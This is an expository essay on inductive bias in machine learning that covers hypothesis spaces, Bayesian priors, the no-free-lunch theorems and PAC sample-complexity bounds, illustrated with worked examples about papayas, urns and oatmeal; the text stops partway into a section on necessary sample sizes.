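# Inductive bias as prior knowledge: why machine learning depends on the choice of hypothesis space

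## What is inductive bias, and in what sense is it prior knowledge?

Inductive bias is whatever leads a learning program to choose one general rule when several fit its data equally well. In machine learning, programs work out rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, but examples alone never determine the rule. Someone who has seen one white swan can sensibly guess that the next will be white too, but the guess follows logically only with an extra premise, such as that all swans share one color. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Inductive Bias*, uses the swan to explain a definition from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, in which a program's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that, added to the data, would turn its predictions into logical deductions. Such an assumption may record what a person already knew about the subject, or it may be an unintended side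 effect of how the program searches for a rule.

### Learning from labeled examples

Much of the theory concerns supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces this setting with a newcomer to a Pacific island who has to learn which papayas are tasty. For each papaya, the input is its color (dark green to dark brown) and its softness (rock hard to mushy), and the label is 1 if it is tasty and 0 if it is not. A hypothesis is a rule that gives a label to every combination of color and softness, including combinations the newcomer has never seen. The hypothesis space is the set of rules that the learner can return.

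The newcomer can calculate a rule's training error, which is the share of already tasted papayas that the rule labels wrongly. The true error is the probability that the rule mislabels a papaya picked at random from the island's supply. The newcomer wants a rule that generalizes, meaning one with a low true error, but cannot compute that error because it depends on papayas that nobody has tasted yet.

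A rule can have zero training error and still have a high true error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a predictor that memorizes the sample. It returns the recorded label for any papaya in the sample and 0 for everything else, so its training error is zero. The papayas are spread evenly over a square of color and softness values, and the tasty ones fill exactly half of its area, so the memorizer's true error is 1/2, no better than a coin toss. This failure is called overfitting. The textbook's remedy is to fix a smaller hypothesis space before looking at any data, for instance only rules of the form "tasty if the color lies between these two values and the softness between those two". Each such rule is a rectangle on a chart of color against softness, and the learner can no longer return the memorizer because it is not a rectangle.

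Learning theory also needs an assumption that connects the papayas already tasted to the ones still to come. The usual one is that all examples are drawn independently from the same source (abbreviated "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). A newcomer who buys from a single stall and then shops all over the island violates this assumption. Even when it holds, a sample can mislead by chance. *Understanding Machine Learning* describes an island where 70% of papayas are tasty but every one in the sample happens to be bad. The learner may then conclude that all papayas are bad, and be wrong 70% of the time. Larger samples make such accidents rarer, but they don't help the memorizer, which fails in the textbook's example even when the sample is drawn properly. Independent draws give no reason to choose between two rules that agree on every papaya tasted so far.

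### Mitchell's definition

Mitchell named the missing ingredient in a 1980 paper, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Bias, on his definition, is any basis for choosing one hypothesis over another besides strict consistency with the training examples. (The same paper argues that a learner without any bias cannot get past the examples it has already seen.)

A toy case from Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, illustrates the definition. A learner has to predict which blocks are stable on a table from two examples: a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. One hypothesis is that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not, and another is that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both fit the examples without error, so the examples give no basis for choosing between them, but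 they disagree about a small blue sphere. A learner that favors size and color wrongly predicts that the sphere is stable, while one that uses only shape correctly predicts that it is not.

Mitchell located bias in both the language in which a learner expresses hypotheses and the procedure it uses to search among them. Gordon and desJardins call these representational and procedural bias. In the blocks example, a designer could leave color and size out of the language, so that the program can only express hypotheses about shape. Or the designer could keep all three features and have the program try hypotheses about shape first. Both designs give the same result on the small blue sphere, but only the second can consider hypotheses about color if color turns out to matter.

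An inductive bias can be a restriction bias, which excludes some hypotheses altogether, or a soft bias, which ranks hypotheses but excludes none. Older papers call these "absolute" and "relative" bias, and many textbooks call the soft kind a "preference bias". In lecture notes on decision trees, Riddle (1999) gives an example of each. The Candidate-Elimination algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples and can be expressed in its limited language, so its bias comes entirely from the limits of that language. ID3 builds decision trees, which are branching series of questions about the features. Trees can express any rule over those features, and ID3's bias comes from searching simple trees before complex ones.

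Riddle considers the soft kind more desirable, and it is easy to see why. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) offers the example of a learner that can only fit straight lines, y = Ax + B, to data whose true relationship is y = x². No quantity of data will fix the error. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows how to soften such a restriction. Let the learner fit a polynomial with many terms, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, and have it minimize

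misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1.

The penalty on each coefficient grows with the power of x it multiplies. If the points fall on a line, the good fit with the smallest penalty is a line. If they curve, the learner uses the curved terms it needs and incurs a larger penalty. Wilson compared a penalized polynomial of order 15 with an unpenalized one and with a plain quadratic, on three problems and a range of sample sizes. The penalized version did at least as well as the others throughout.

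Wilson concludes that restriction biases are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, but *Solomonoff induction*, a 2026 paper on the theory of universal prediction, holds that every learning method must have restrictive inductive assumptions. The disagreement is probably partly one of degree. A soft bias that ranks a rule very low will not select it until a great deal of data supports it, and on a small sample this is hard to distinguish from excluding the rule.

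### Two other things called bias

Statisticians used the word "bias" first, with a different meaning. *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms* (Dietterich and Kong, 1995) compares the two meanings. A learner's statistical bias at a given input is its average prediction there, across many separate training samples of the same size, minus the true value. This difference is the learner's systematic error. For example, if the truth is a sine wave and the learner fits straight lines, the averaged line misses every bump. Variance measures how far the individual predictions scatter around their average. Leaving aside noise in the test values, the expected squared error is the squared statistical bias plus the variance.

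Inductive bias is a property of the learner's design, while statistical bias is an error that the design produces on a given problem at a given sample size. Dietterich and Kong measured how the first affects the second. They ran C4.5, a decision-tree program, on an artificial problem with six classes and sloping boundaries, which suits it badly because its trees cut only parallel to the axes. It made 2,834 errors on average, 1,788 of them systematic and 1,046 from variance. Then they forbade small leaves, which keeps the trees small and so strengthens the inductive bias. Systematic errors rose to 4,281, and errors from variance fell to 195. The nearest-neighbor method, which gives each new point the label of the closest known example and has a very weak bias, made 377 systematic errors and 1,697 from variance. A strong inductive bias makes a learner's predictions vary less from one training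 sample to another, but whether those predictions are correct depends on the problem.

In the news, "bias" has another sense, social bias. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the word's uses, starts from press and scientific reports of "sexist" or "discriminatory" systems, and notes that authors within the field often don't define what they mean by the word. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) defines social bias as disproportionate weight for or against a person or group, usually in a way that people consider unfair. A hiring program that learns from a firm's past prejudice has a social bias. If the program also prefers small decision trees, that preference is an inductive bias, and removing it would not make the program fairer. One can reasonably demand a learner without prejudice, but not one without inductive bias, which *The Technology of Outrage* calls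 unavoidable.

### Which biases count as knowledge?

Gordon and desJardins treat background knowledge as information used to select a bias, not as a bias itself. In their example, an engineer faces 200 features and knows that only 50 of them are relevant, but does not know the rule that connects those 50 to the answer. The engineer's knowledge is a fact about the domain, while the resulting bias is that the learner ignores the other 150 features. The learner would run identically if it ignored them because of a guess or a programming slip.

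Mitchell's 1980 paper lists five kinds of useful bias, some of which are closer to knowledge than others. Factual knowledge of the domain is the clearest case, and the engineer's 50 features are an example.

Knowledge of where the training data come from is also factual, though it concerns the examples and not the rule behind them. A pupil who knows that a teacher picked the examples can assume they were meant to make a point, so if two examples differ in only one respect, that respect probably matters. Examples from nature aren't chosen to help the learner, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that a spammer may choose examples to mislead the filter. The same two examples therefore justify different conclusions depending on their source. The i.i.d. assumption is also a claim about where the data come from.

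The intended use of a rule is a different kind of reason for choosing it. Suppose the newcomer minds a bad papaya far more than a missed good one. The newcomer should then pick a small rectangle among those that fit the sample, and refuse doubtful fruit. This is a good reason for choosing one hypothesis over another, so it meets Mitchell's definition. But it reflects what the newcomer wants rather than knowledge about papayas, so it gives no ground for thinking that the small rectangle is closer to the truth.

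Mitchell also lists a bias toward simple and general hypotheses. On its own, this too is a preference. It becomes knowledge if someone has reason to believe that the rules in the domain are simple when expressed in the language the learner uses. A preference for simple rules means little until someone specifies how to measure simplicity. *Solomonoff induction* points out that any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring the length of descriptions, so any predictor can count as favoring simplicity by some measure.

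The last of the five is analogy with earlier learning. If a program has learned to recognize an arch and a tower from descriptions of their blocks, and the age of a block never mattered, it can give age a low priority when it learns the next structure. This bias rests on evidence from other tasks. It helps only to the extent that the new task resembles the old ones, which the program cannot check in advance.

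Many biases fit none of these. According to *The Technology of Outrage*, when neural network researchers report that a method works better for one kind of data than another, they are noticing biases in its architecture, training procedure or measure of error, and they may not understand all of them. Such a bias can match the world very well even if nobody knew the relevant fact.

### A prior is an inductive bias

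Bayesian statistics makes the link between bias and belief exact. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses that it fixes before seeing the data. The prior is its only free choice, because the update follows a fixed rule. The learner multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observations, then rescales the results to sum to one.

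Yudkowsky illustrates this with an urn of ten balls, some red and some white, from which someone draws without putting any back. We can compare three beliefs about how the urn was filled. In the first, someone tossed a fair coin to decide each ball's color. (Yudkowsky's first post has a monkey that picks red with probability 1/4, but a fair coin makes the comparison cleaner.) In the second, someone picked a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and used it as the chance of red for all ten balls. In the third, someone put in exactly five red balls and five white. Under all three beliefs, the probability that the first ball is red is 1/2. Then the first three draws are all red.

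| Belief about the urn | Chance of three reds in a row | Chance of four reds in a row | Chance that the fourth is red, after three reds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin for each ball | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| One unknown proportion, uniform prior | 1/4 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Exactly five red and five white | 1/12 | 1/42 | 2/7 |

The last column is the third divided by the second. For the coin, the draws so far are irrelevant because each toss was separate. For the known urn, seven balls remain and two of them are red. The middle row requires integrating over p, the chance of red, from 0 to 1. Three reds have probability p³, which averages to 1/4, and four reds have probability p⁴, which averages to 1/5. In general, after R red and W white balls, this learner assigns probability (R + 1)/(R + W + 2) to the next ball being red, a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession.

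Three red balls thus raise one learner's estimate, lower another's and leave the third's unchanged, although all three apply the same rule of inference to the same data. Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Priors as Mathematical Objects* (2007), describes the prior as a distribution over whole sequences of draws, so the estimate of 1/2 that the learners shared at the start was not their prior. For Laplace's learner, the sequence red, white, white, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/60. A table of these probabilities for all 1,024 possible sequences of ten draws contains both the learner's starting information and its way of learning, and therefore everything it will conclude from any of those sequences.

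The urn also shows that giving every possibility some probability is not enough for learning. The urn has eleven possible contents, from no red balls to ten, and the uniform prior gives each a probability of 1/11. The coin prior also excludes none of them; even ten red balls has a probability of 1/1,024. Yet a learner who starts from the coin prior never improves its guess about the next ball, because it treats every sequence of draws as equally probable. The balls already drawn therefore give it no information about those not yet drawn.

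Which of the three priors is best depends on how the balls got into the urn. If someone watched five balls of each color being counted out, the third prior expresses what that person knows. Someone who merely guessed "five and five" has the same prior and makes the same predictions. If the urn holds ten red balls, the guesser will grow more confident that the next ball will be white with each red ball drawn, up to the fifth. Yudkowsky concludes that a learner benefits from having many correct inductive biases, but that incorrect ones leave it worse off than having none. An inductive bias therefore has the form of prior knowledge even if nobody knew anything, but it counts as knowledge when it is true and someone had grounds for it.

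### Large enough and small enough

In the standard statement, from *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000), a hypothesis space has to be large enough to contain a solution to the problem and small enough to ensure good generalization from a small number of examples. If the space contains no good solution, the learner will fail no matter how much data it receives. Baxter writes that choosing the space is often the hardest problem in a machine learning task, and that once someone has found a suitable bias, the remaining learning is often straightforward. A human expert usually supplies the bias by hand, for example by selecting the features. The best possible bias would be a space containing only the optimal hypothesis, but finding that hypothesis is the problem the learner was supposed to solve.

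## Why can a learner with no bias not generalize?

Mitchell's 1980 paper explains why a learner cannot generalize beyond its examples if it allows every possible rule and lets the data decide among them. A designer who does not know which hypothesis space to choose might build such a learner to avoid the choice.

### Mitchell's argument

The argument concerns the version space, the set of all hypotheses in the hypothesis space that agree with every training example. The Candidate-Elimination algorithm maintains this set by deleting hypotheses as examples contradict them. If all the remaining hypotheses give a new input the same label, the learner can adopt that label. If they disagree, the learner can at best take a vote among them.

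Suppose the hypothesis space contains every possible rule, one for each set of inputs that might be the positive ones. For any surviving rule and any input x that is not in the training data, there is another rule that gives x the opposite label and agrees on every other input. This second rule is in the space because every rule is, and it survives because no training example involves x. The surviving rules therefore form pairs that differ only on x, and exactly half of them label x positive. The vote is tied on every unseen input, however many examples the learner has had, so the learner can only look up the labels it has stored.

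Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a small example in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for labeling them tasty or not. Suppose someone tastes the six kinds that are not both hot and bright, and finds none of the six tasty. Four of the 256 rules fit these observations, one for each way of labeling the two remaining kinds. For each remaining kind, two of the four rules predict that it is tasty and two predict that it is not.

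A learner that considers only rules based on at most one feature has eight rules to choose from: "always tasty", "never tasty", and two for each feature. Only "never tasty" fits the same six bowls, so this learner predicts that the hot, bright bowls are bad too. It may be wrong, since oatmeal might be good exactly when it is both hot and bright, a rule this learner cannot express. But it does make a prediction, and because the data were the same, the prediction comes from the restriction. A learner could also keep all 256 rules and rank them, as ID3 ranks small trees above large ones. That is a soft bias, and Mitchell's argument applies only to a learner with no preference among the rules that fit the data.

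Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, extend the count to more than two labels. With n inputs, k labels and m inputs already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit the data, and kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them assign any given label to any given unseen input. In their example, an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and the learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Of the 19¹⁶ functions that fit the data (about 288 quintillion), equal numbers send 0 to each of the 19 possible values, although most people would guess that 0 goes to 0.

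Testing on fresh examples doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose a statistician randomly picks functions that fit the training data until one also passes a test on held-out data. That function's predictions are still as random as before on every input outside both sets.

### The theorems of Wolpert and Schaffer

A procedure that favors no kind of problem cannot beat a coin toss on a particular kind of average, even if it looks for patterns in the data instead of counting rules. Wolpert and Schaffer proved this in the 1990s, and their results became known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

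The theorems cover every learning algorithm, in the sense of any fixed function that takes a training set and returns a rule. Suppose that there are finitely many possible inputs and that the training set has fewer examples than there are inputs. A learning situation is a probability distribution that generates inputs together with their labels, tasty or not. The error is the probability that the returned rule mislabels an input that is absent from the training set. Then, for every algorithm A,

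average error of A on unseen inputs = 1/2,

where the average runs over all learning situations with uniform weight, and over the training sets that each situation can produce. Wolpert and Schaffer's own versions are slightly more general. They allow any distribution of inputs and average uniformly only over the ways of labeling them. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, expressed the result as a balance: whatever an algorithm gains over guessing in some situations, it loses by the same amount in the rest. The theorems also assume that an error is simply a wrong label, and they need not hold for other ways of scoring predictions.

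The theorems apply only to error on unseen inputs, and learners can differ when all inputs are counted. With the eight kinds of oatmeal, a learner that memorizes six labels and guesses the other two has an average error of 1/8 over all eight kinds. A learner that contradicts all six examples and also guesses the other two has an average error of 7/8. The theorems leave out the six known labels because reciting them is not generalization. Most of learning theory counts all inputs, seen and unseen, but Wolpert considers the error on unseen inputs the more natural measure.

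Sterkenburg and Grünwald show where the 1/2 comes from with an even smaller problem. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only the record of earlier mornings. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. An algorithm needs a guess for each of seven possible records (none, T, N, TT, TN, NT, NN), so there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms. The table gives the share of wrong guesses for three of them. The last two use the previous day's result, so on the first morning, when there is none, they guess "tasty".

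| History | Always "tasty" | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| TTN | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| TNT | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| TNN | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| NTT | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| NTN | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| NNT | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| NNN | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each column contains one 0, three entries of 1/3, three of 2/3 and one 1, and the same holds for the other 125 algorithms. For any algorithm, each history produces a list of right and wrong guesses. Two different histories never produce the same list, because on the first morning when they differ, the algorithm has the same record in both and makes the same guess, which is right in one history and wrong in the other. The eight histories therefore produce all eight possible lists: one without mistakes, three with one mistake, three with two, and one with three. If all histories are equally probable, each algorithm's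 average error is 1/2.

### A theorem about the worst case

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook contains a different theorem under the same name. For any learning algorithm for yes-or-no labels, and any sample size smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there exist a rule f and a distribution of inputs labeled by f on which the algorithm fails. With probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the sample, it returns a rule whose true error, counted over all inputs, is at least 1/8. The problem is solvable, since a learner that always returns f makes no errors on it.

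The proof uses 2m equally probable inputs and all 2²ᵐ ways of labeling them. A sample of m examples leaves at least half of these inputs unseen. On each unseen input the labelings pair off as in Mitchell's argument, so the algorithm is wrong for half of the labelings. Averaged over labelings, its error on all 2m inputs is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and at least one labeling must give an expected error of 1/4 or more. For that labeling, the error rate is at least 1/8 with a probability of at least 1/7. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so if the probability were below 1/7, the expected error would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4.

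This proof uses a uniform average only to show that at least one bad labeling exists. The conclusion does not depend on how common such problems are. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalizes the theorem in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) proves several results of this kind for learners that predict an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Belot calls such results absolute because they need no weighting of problems. Here, a learner succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on. Every learner then has an "evil twin" that succeeds only on sequences where the first one fails, such as a learner that always makes the opposite guess.

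For every learner, there is also a second learner that succeeds on all the same sequences and at least one more, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The first learner gets every digit wrong on the sequence in which each digit is the opposite of its guess. The second learner predicts this sequence until the data differ from it, then copies the first. It therefore gets this whole sequence right, and on any other sequence it eventually makes the same predictions as the first learner. So in Belot's setting some learners are strictly better than others, but none is best.

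### Are all algorithms equally good?

The no-free-lunch theorems concern average performance over all problems, though people often summarize them as proof that all learning algorithms are equally good. Wolpert encouraged this reading in the 1990s by writing that all algorithms are equivalent "on average", but the equivalence depends on how the average weights each problem. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted that Schaffer's law is true but objected that it adds up performance over all problems without regard to how probable each one is, which makes it relevant only in a uniformly random universe.

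If every labeling is equally likely, the label of an unseen input is a coin toss, whatever the learner has seen. Assuming a uniform distribution over labelings is like believing that a fair coin decided the color of each ball in an urn, but it extends that belief to every learning problem. All algorithms do equally well under this assumption because nothing can be learned, which is no reason to think they do equally well when learning is possible.

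Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's observation that the uniform distribution, which can look like a neutral expression of ignorance, is a very strong assumption. Over infinite sequences of two outcomes, it gives probability 1 to the set of sequences that no computer program can generate and in which both outcomes are equally frequent in the long run.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that the theorems recommend a uniform distribution, and treats it as a tool for comparing algorithms. The comparison rests on a formula for expected performance:

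expected performance of A = Σ P(f) × (performance of A on f), summed over all problems f.

P(f), the probability that problem f comes up, depends only on the world, while the other factor depends only on the algorithm. An algorithm does well to the extent that the two factors are aligned. By the no-free-lunch theorem, every algorithm's performance summed over all problems is the same, so an algorithm that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others.

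Wolpert concludes that nobody can defend an algorithm merely by pointing out that the real world is not uniform. In the oatmeal table, suppose that only TTT and NNN ever occur, with equal probability. Then "same as yesterday" has an average error of 1/6, and "opposite of yesterday" has 5/6. If only TNT and NTN occur, the errors are reversed. Neither distribution is uniform, yet they favor opposite algorithms. Wolpert also argues, in an early paper titled *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, that no purely a priori reasoning links success on the training set to success elsewhere, so anyone who relies on such a link is assuming something about the physical universe.

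Wolpert applies the theorem to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing among algorithms. The user trains each candidate on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one with the most. The theorem covers both because both are fixed procedures that turn data into rules, so they perform equally well when averaged over all problems. Wolpert concludes that preferring cross-validation must depend on some assumption about which problems occur, not that anyone should use anti-cross-validation. The assumption is undisputed, but nobody has managed to write it down. Wolpert also speculates that cross-validation might be justified because equal averages still allow one method to win by margins that the other never achieves.

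Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert has put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Wolpert argued in 1996 that the uniform distribution is typical, because algorithms also perform equally well when averaged over all possible distributions P(f). They reply that this second average gives all distributions equal weight, so the original objection applies to it too. They also doubt that a probability distribution over learning problems has a definite meaning. If it describes someone's degrees of belief, the uniform choice needs a defense, and philosophers and statisticians have long abandoned the idea that it is objectively neutral. If it describes physical chances, Wolpert needs to explain where those chances come from.

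A weaker statement holds without assuming a distribution over problems. For any algorithm that uses data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. This shows that a learner needs a bias, but it doesn't support the idea that all biases are equally good.

### Random labels and real ones

Whether real machine learning problems look like draws from a uniform distribution is partly an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) study it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* by measuring how far datasets can be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has a very short program. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. At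 most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of the strings of a given length can be shortened by k bits or more, so fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

Prediction and compression are closely linked. If a classifier assigns high probabilities to the correct labels, a code based on those probabilities can record the labels in few bits. The full cost of storing the labels this way also includes the length of the classifier itself. Random labels are almost always incompressible, so a classifier can save bits on them only by being about as long as what it saves. Goldblum and colleagues turn this into a no-free-lunch theorem. Let n labels come uniformly at random from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p then satisfies

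CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c).

CE(p) is the cross-entropy, an average penalty that grows as p assigns lower probabilities to the actual labels. Random guessing has a penalty of ln C. K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier, and c is a small constant. If K(p) stays fixed while n grows, the subtracted term shrinks toward zero. A classifier of limited complexity therefore cannot do noticeably better than guessing on a large enough random dataset, even on the examples it was trained on.

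Real labels, however, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of various datasets with trained neural networks, and included the bits needed to store the networks in the compressed size. For most of the tabular datasets, this total was well below the labels' uncompressed size. They also compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images. Savings of this size would almost never occur if the labels were uniformly random.

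These measurements are good evidence that the uniform average does not represent the problems learners actually face, but they do not refute the theorems, which cover all possible problems. Wolpert had already answered an earlier argument based on Kolmogorov complexity. He noted that the argument assumes a prior in favor of short programs, and that the theorems allow some algorithms to do better under such a prior. His answer has less force against Goldblum and colleagues, who measured compressibility in actual data. But expecting the next dataset to be compressible too is itself a generalization from the datasets they measured.

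Even a learner that could assume the rule is simple would have to choose a measure of simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with the function on the numbers 0 to 18. If all arithmetic is done with remainders after division by 19, f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) both fit the three observations, but f₁(0) = 0 and f₂(0) = 9. The size of the hypothesis space gives no reason to prefer f₁, because f₁ is one of the 361 functions of the form a₁x + a₀ and f₂ is one of the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. The second space looks contrived because of a preference that people already had, which the three observations do not support. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that every method that makes meaningful predictions starts from a bias external to its data, and the same counting applies to a learner that tries to get its bias from earlier problems.

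### Guarantees relative to a hypothesis space

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that learning theory can still recommend algorithms, even though every learner needs a bias and no bias has an unconditional defense. They distinguish two kinds of algorithm. A data-only algorithm takes data and returns a rule, and the no-free-lunch theorems are about algorithms of this kind. A model-dependent algorithm takes both data and a hypothesis space, which they call a model. Many standard methods are model-dependent. Empirical risk minimization, for example, returns the rule with the lowest training error in a given space, so it can't return anything until someone supplies the space. Bayesian updating likewise needs a prior.

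On this view it makes little sense to ask what the world must be like for empirical risk minimization to succeed, because the method carries no particular hypothesis space of its own. One can ask whether it makes good use of whatever space it receives, and here proofs are available. Let F be a finite hypothesis space and let n examples come independently from one source. Whatever the source is, the expected true error of the method exceeds that of the best rule in F by at most

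√(ln|F| / 2n),

where |F| is the number of rules in F. The opposite method, which returns the rule with the highest training error, comes within the same distance of the worst rule in F. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee relative to the list of algorithms it chooses from, while anti-cross-validation approaches the worst algorithm on the list. To call the two members of either pair equally justified seems to Sterkenburg and Grünwald "an aberration".

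This is compatible with an average error of 1/2 for both methods. In a uniformly random world with a very large number of inputs, every rule in a space of moderate size mislabels about half of them. The best rule is then barely better than the worst, so finding it reduces error very little. Minimizing training error helps only when the space contains a rule clearly better than the rest. The worst-case theorem is also compatible with this, because when empirical risk minimization with one space fails badly on a problem that another learner solves, the other learner must be using a different space.

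Wolpert argues that guarantees of this kind don't justify advice about which algorithm to use. They hold the problem fixed and average over possible datasets, whereas a real learner has one dataset and doesn't know the problem. They also count error on inputs the learner has already seen. Wolpert maintains that no conclusion about unseen inputs follows without a prior over problems, no matter how many inputs there are. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply to the objection about seen inputs by saying that error on all inputs and error on unseen inputs often nearly coincide in practice.

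The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Sterkenburg and Grünwald grant that their guarantees give reason to expect low error only if there is reason to believe that the hypothesis space contains a good rule. That belief needs justification, which will rest on further assumptions, and they accept that this leads back to the general problem of induction. The assumption that examples are drawn independently from one source also needs justification. They also concede that the distinction is hard to apply to deep neural networks, where the method and the hypothesis space are difficult to separate.

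### Does every problem need its own bias?

No algorithm does well on all possible problems, but Goldblum and colleagues argue that the ones people care about are a tiny fraction of these and may have enough in common for a single bias to work. They therefore reject the conclusion, which practitioners often draw from the no-free-lunch theorems, that one must inspect each problem and select a learner to suit it. The history of the field gives their argument some support, since researchers once designed separate methods for images and text, and a single type of neural network, the transformer, now handles both.

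Goldblum and colleagues also trained networks designed for image recognition on tables about subjects such as ad clicks and airline delays, arranging the columns as the pixels of an image. The tables have no spatial structure for such networks to exploit, yet the networks fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones. A mathematical bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy on new examples. Part of an image network's bias is evidently useful for data very different from images.

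Much of the selection that remains can be automated. One way is to use a flexible hypothesis space with a penalty on complexity, as in Wilson's polynomial example. Another is to choose among many candidates by cross-validation, which adds little error. For a simple form that trains on half of the data and tests on the other half, Sterkenburg and Grünwald bound the extra expected error from choosing among m algorithms with n examples by √(ln m / n). With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, this is less than three percentage points. The combined procedure is still a single learning algorithm with its own bias, so it fails on some problems.

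A learner with a very general bias can also do worse than one designed with more knowledge of the problem. Ebtekar and colleagues analyze an idealized learner, too demanding for any real computer, that mixes the predictions of all programs and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of about 2 to the power −ℓ. On any sequence of data, its total loss in bits exceeds that of any given program by at most about ℓ. A short program therefore has little advantage over it. But a specialist's program may be long because it contains a lot of background information, and the general learner may then need many examples to make up for lacking it.

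## How many examples does a good hypothesis space save?

Learning theory can roughly estimate how many examples prior knowledge saves, usually with Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. In this model, a learner receives examples labeled by an unknown rule, the target. With high probability, it must return a rule with low true error, whatever distribution the inputs come from. The number of examples it needs is called the sample complexity.

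### A bound for finite hypothesis spaces

Suppose that the hypothesis space H is finite and contains the target, and that the learner returns any hypothesis that fits all its examples. Then it needs no more than

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. Here |H| is the number of hypotheses and ln is the natural logarithm. The user chooses the other two quantities. The highest true error the user will accept is ε, and δ is the acceptable probability that an unlucky sample leads the learner to a rule with a higher error than that.

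To derive the formula, call a hypothesis bad if its true error is above ε. A bad hypothesis labels a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The learner can fail only if at least one bad hypothesis fits the whole sample. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the learner fails with probability at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula. The size of the space matters because every additional hypothesis is another chance for a bad one to fit the sample by luck.

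With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. Let ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, and suppose an expert knows that the target is a conjunction, a rule such as "positive if feature 3 is yes and feature 7 is no". For each feature, a conjunction can require a yes, require a no, or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. The natural logarithm of 3²⁰ is only 22.0, and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so 266 examples are enough. The table compares this with other hypothesis spaces for the same 20 features.

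| Hypothesis space | Number of hypotheses | Sufficient number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule that uses only two known features | 16 | 74 |
| Any rule that uses at most two features, not known in advance | 1,942 | 122 |
| Conjunctions | 3.5 billion | 266 |
| Every possible rule | 2^1,048,576 | 7.3 million |

Because the formula contains the logarithm of |H|, halving the space saves ln 2/ε examples, which is about seven here. One can think of each halving as the answer to a yes-or-no question about the target. Knowing that the target is a conjunction is worth more than a million such answers. Extra confidence is cheap by comparison: cutting δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 adds 46 examples. Extra accuracy is not, since cutting ε to 0.01 multiplies the total by ten. (A refinement divides δ among the hypotheses according to a prior, so that probable hypotheses need fewer examples.)

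### How many examples are necessary?

The formula shows that 7.3 million examples are enough for the unrestricted learner, but not that it needs that many. That figure is almost seven times the number of possible inputs, which suggests that it is far too high.

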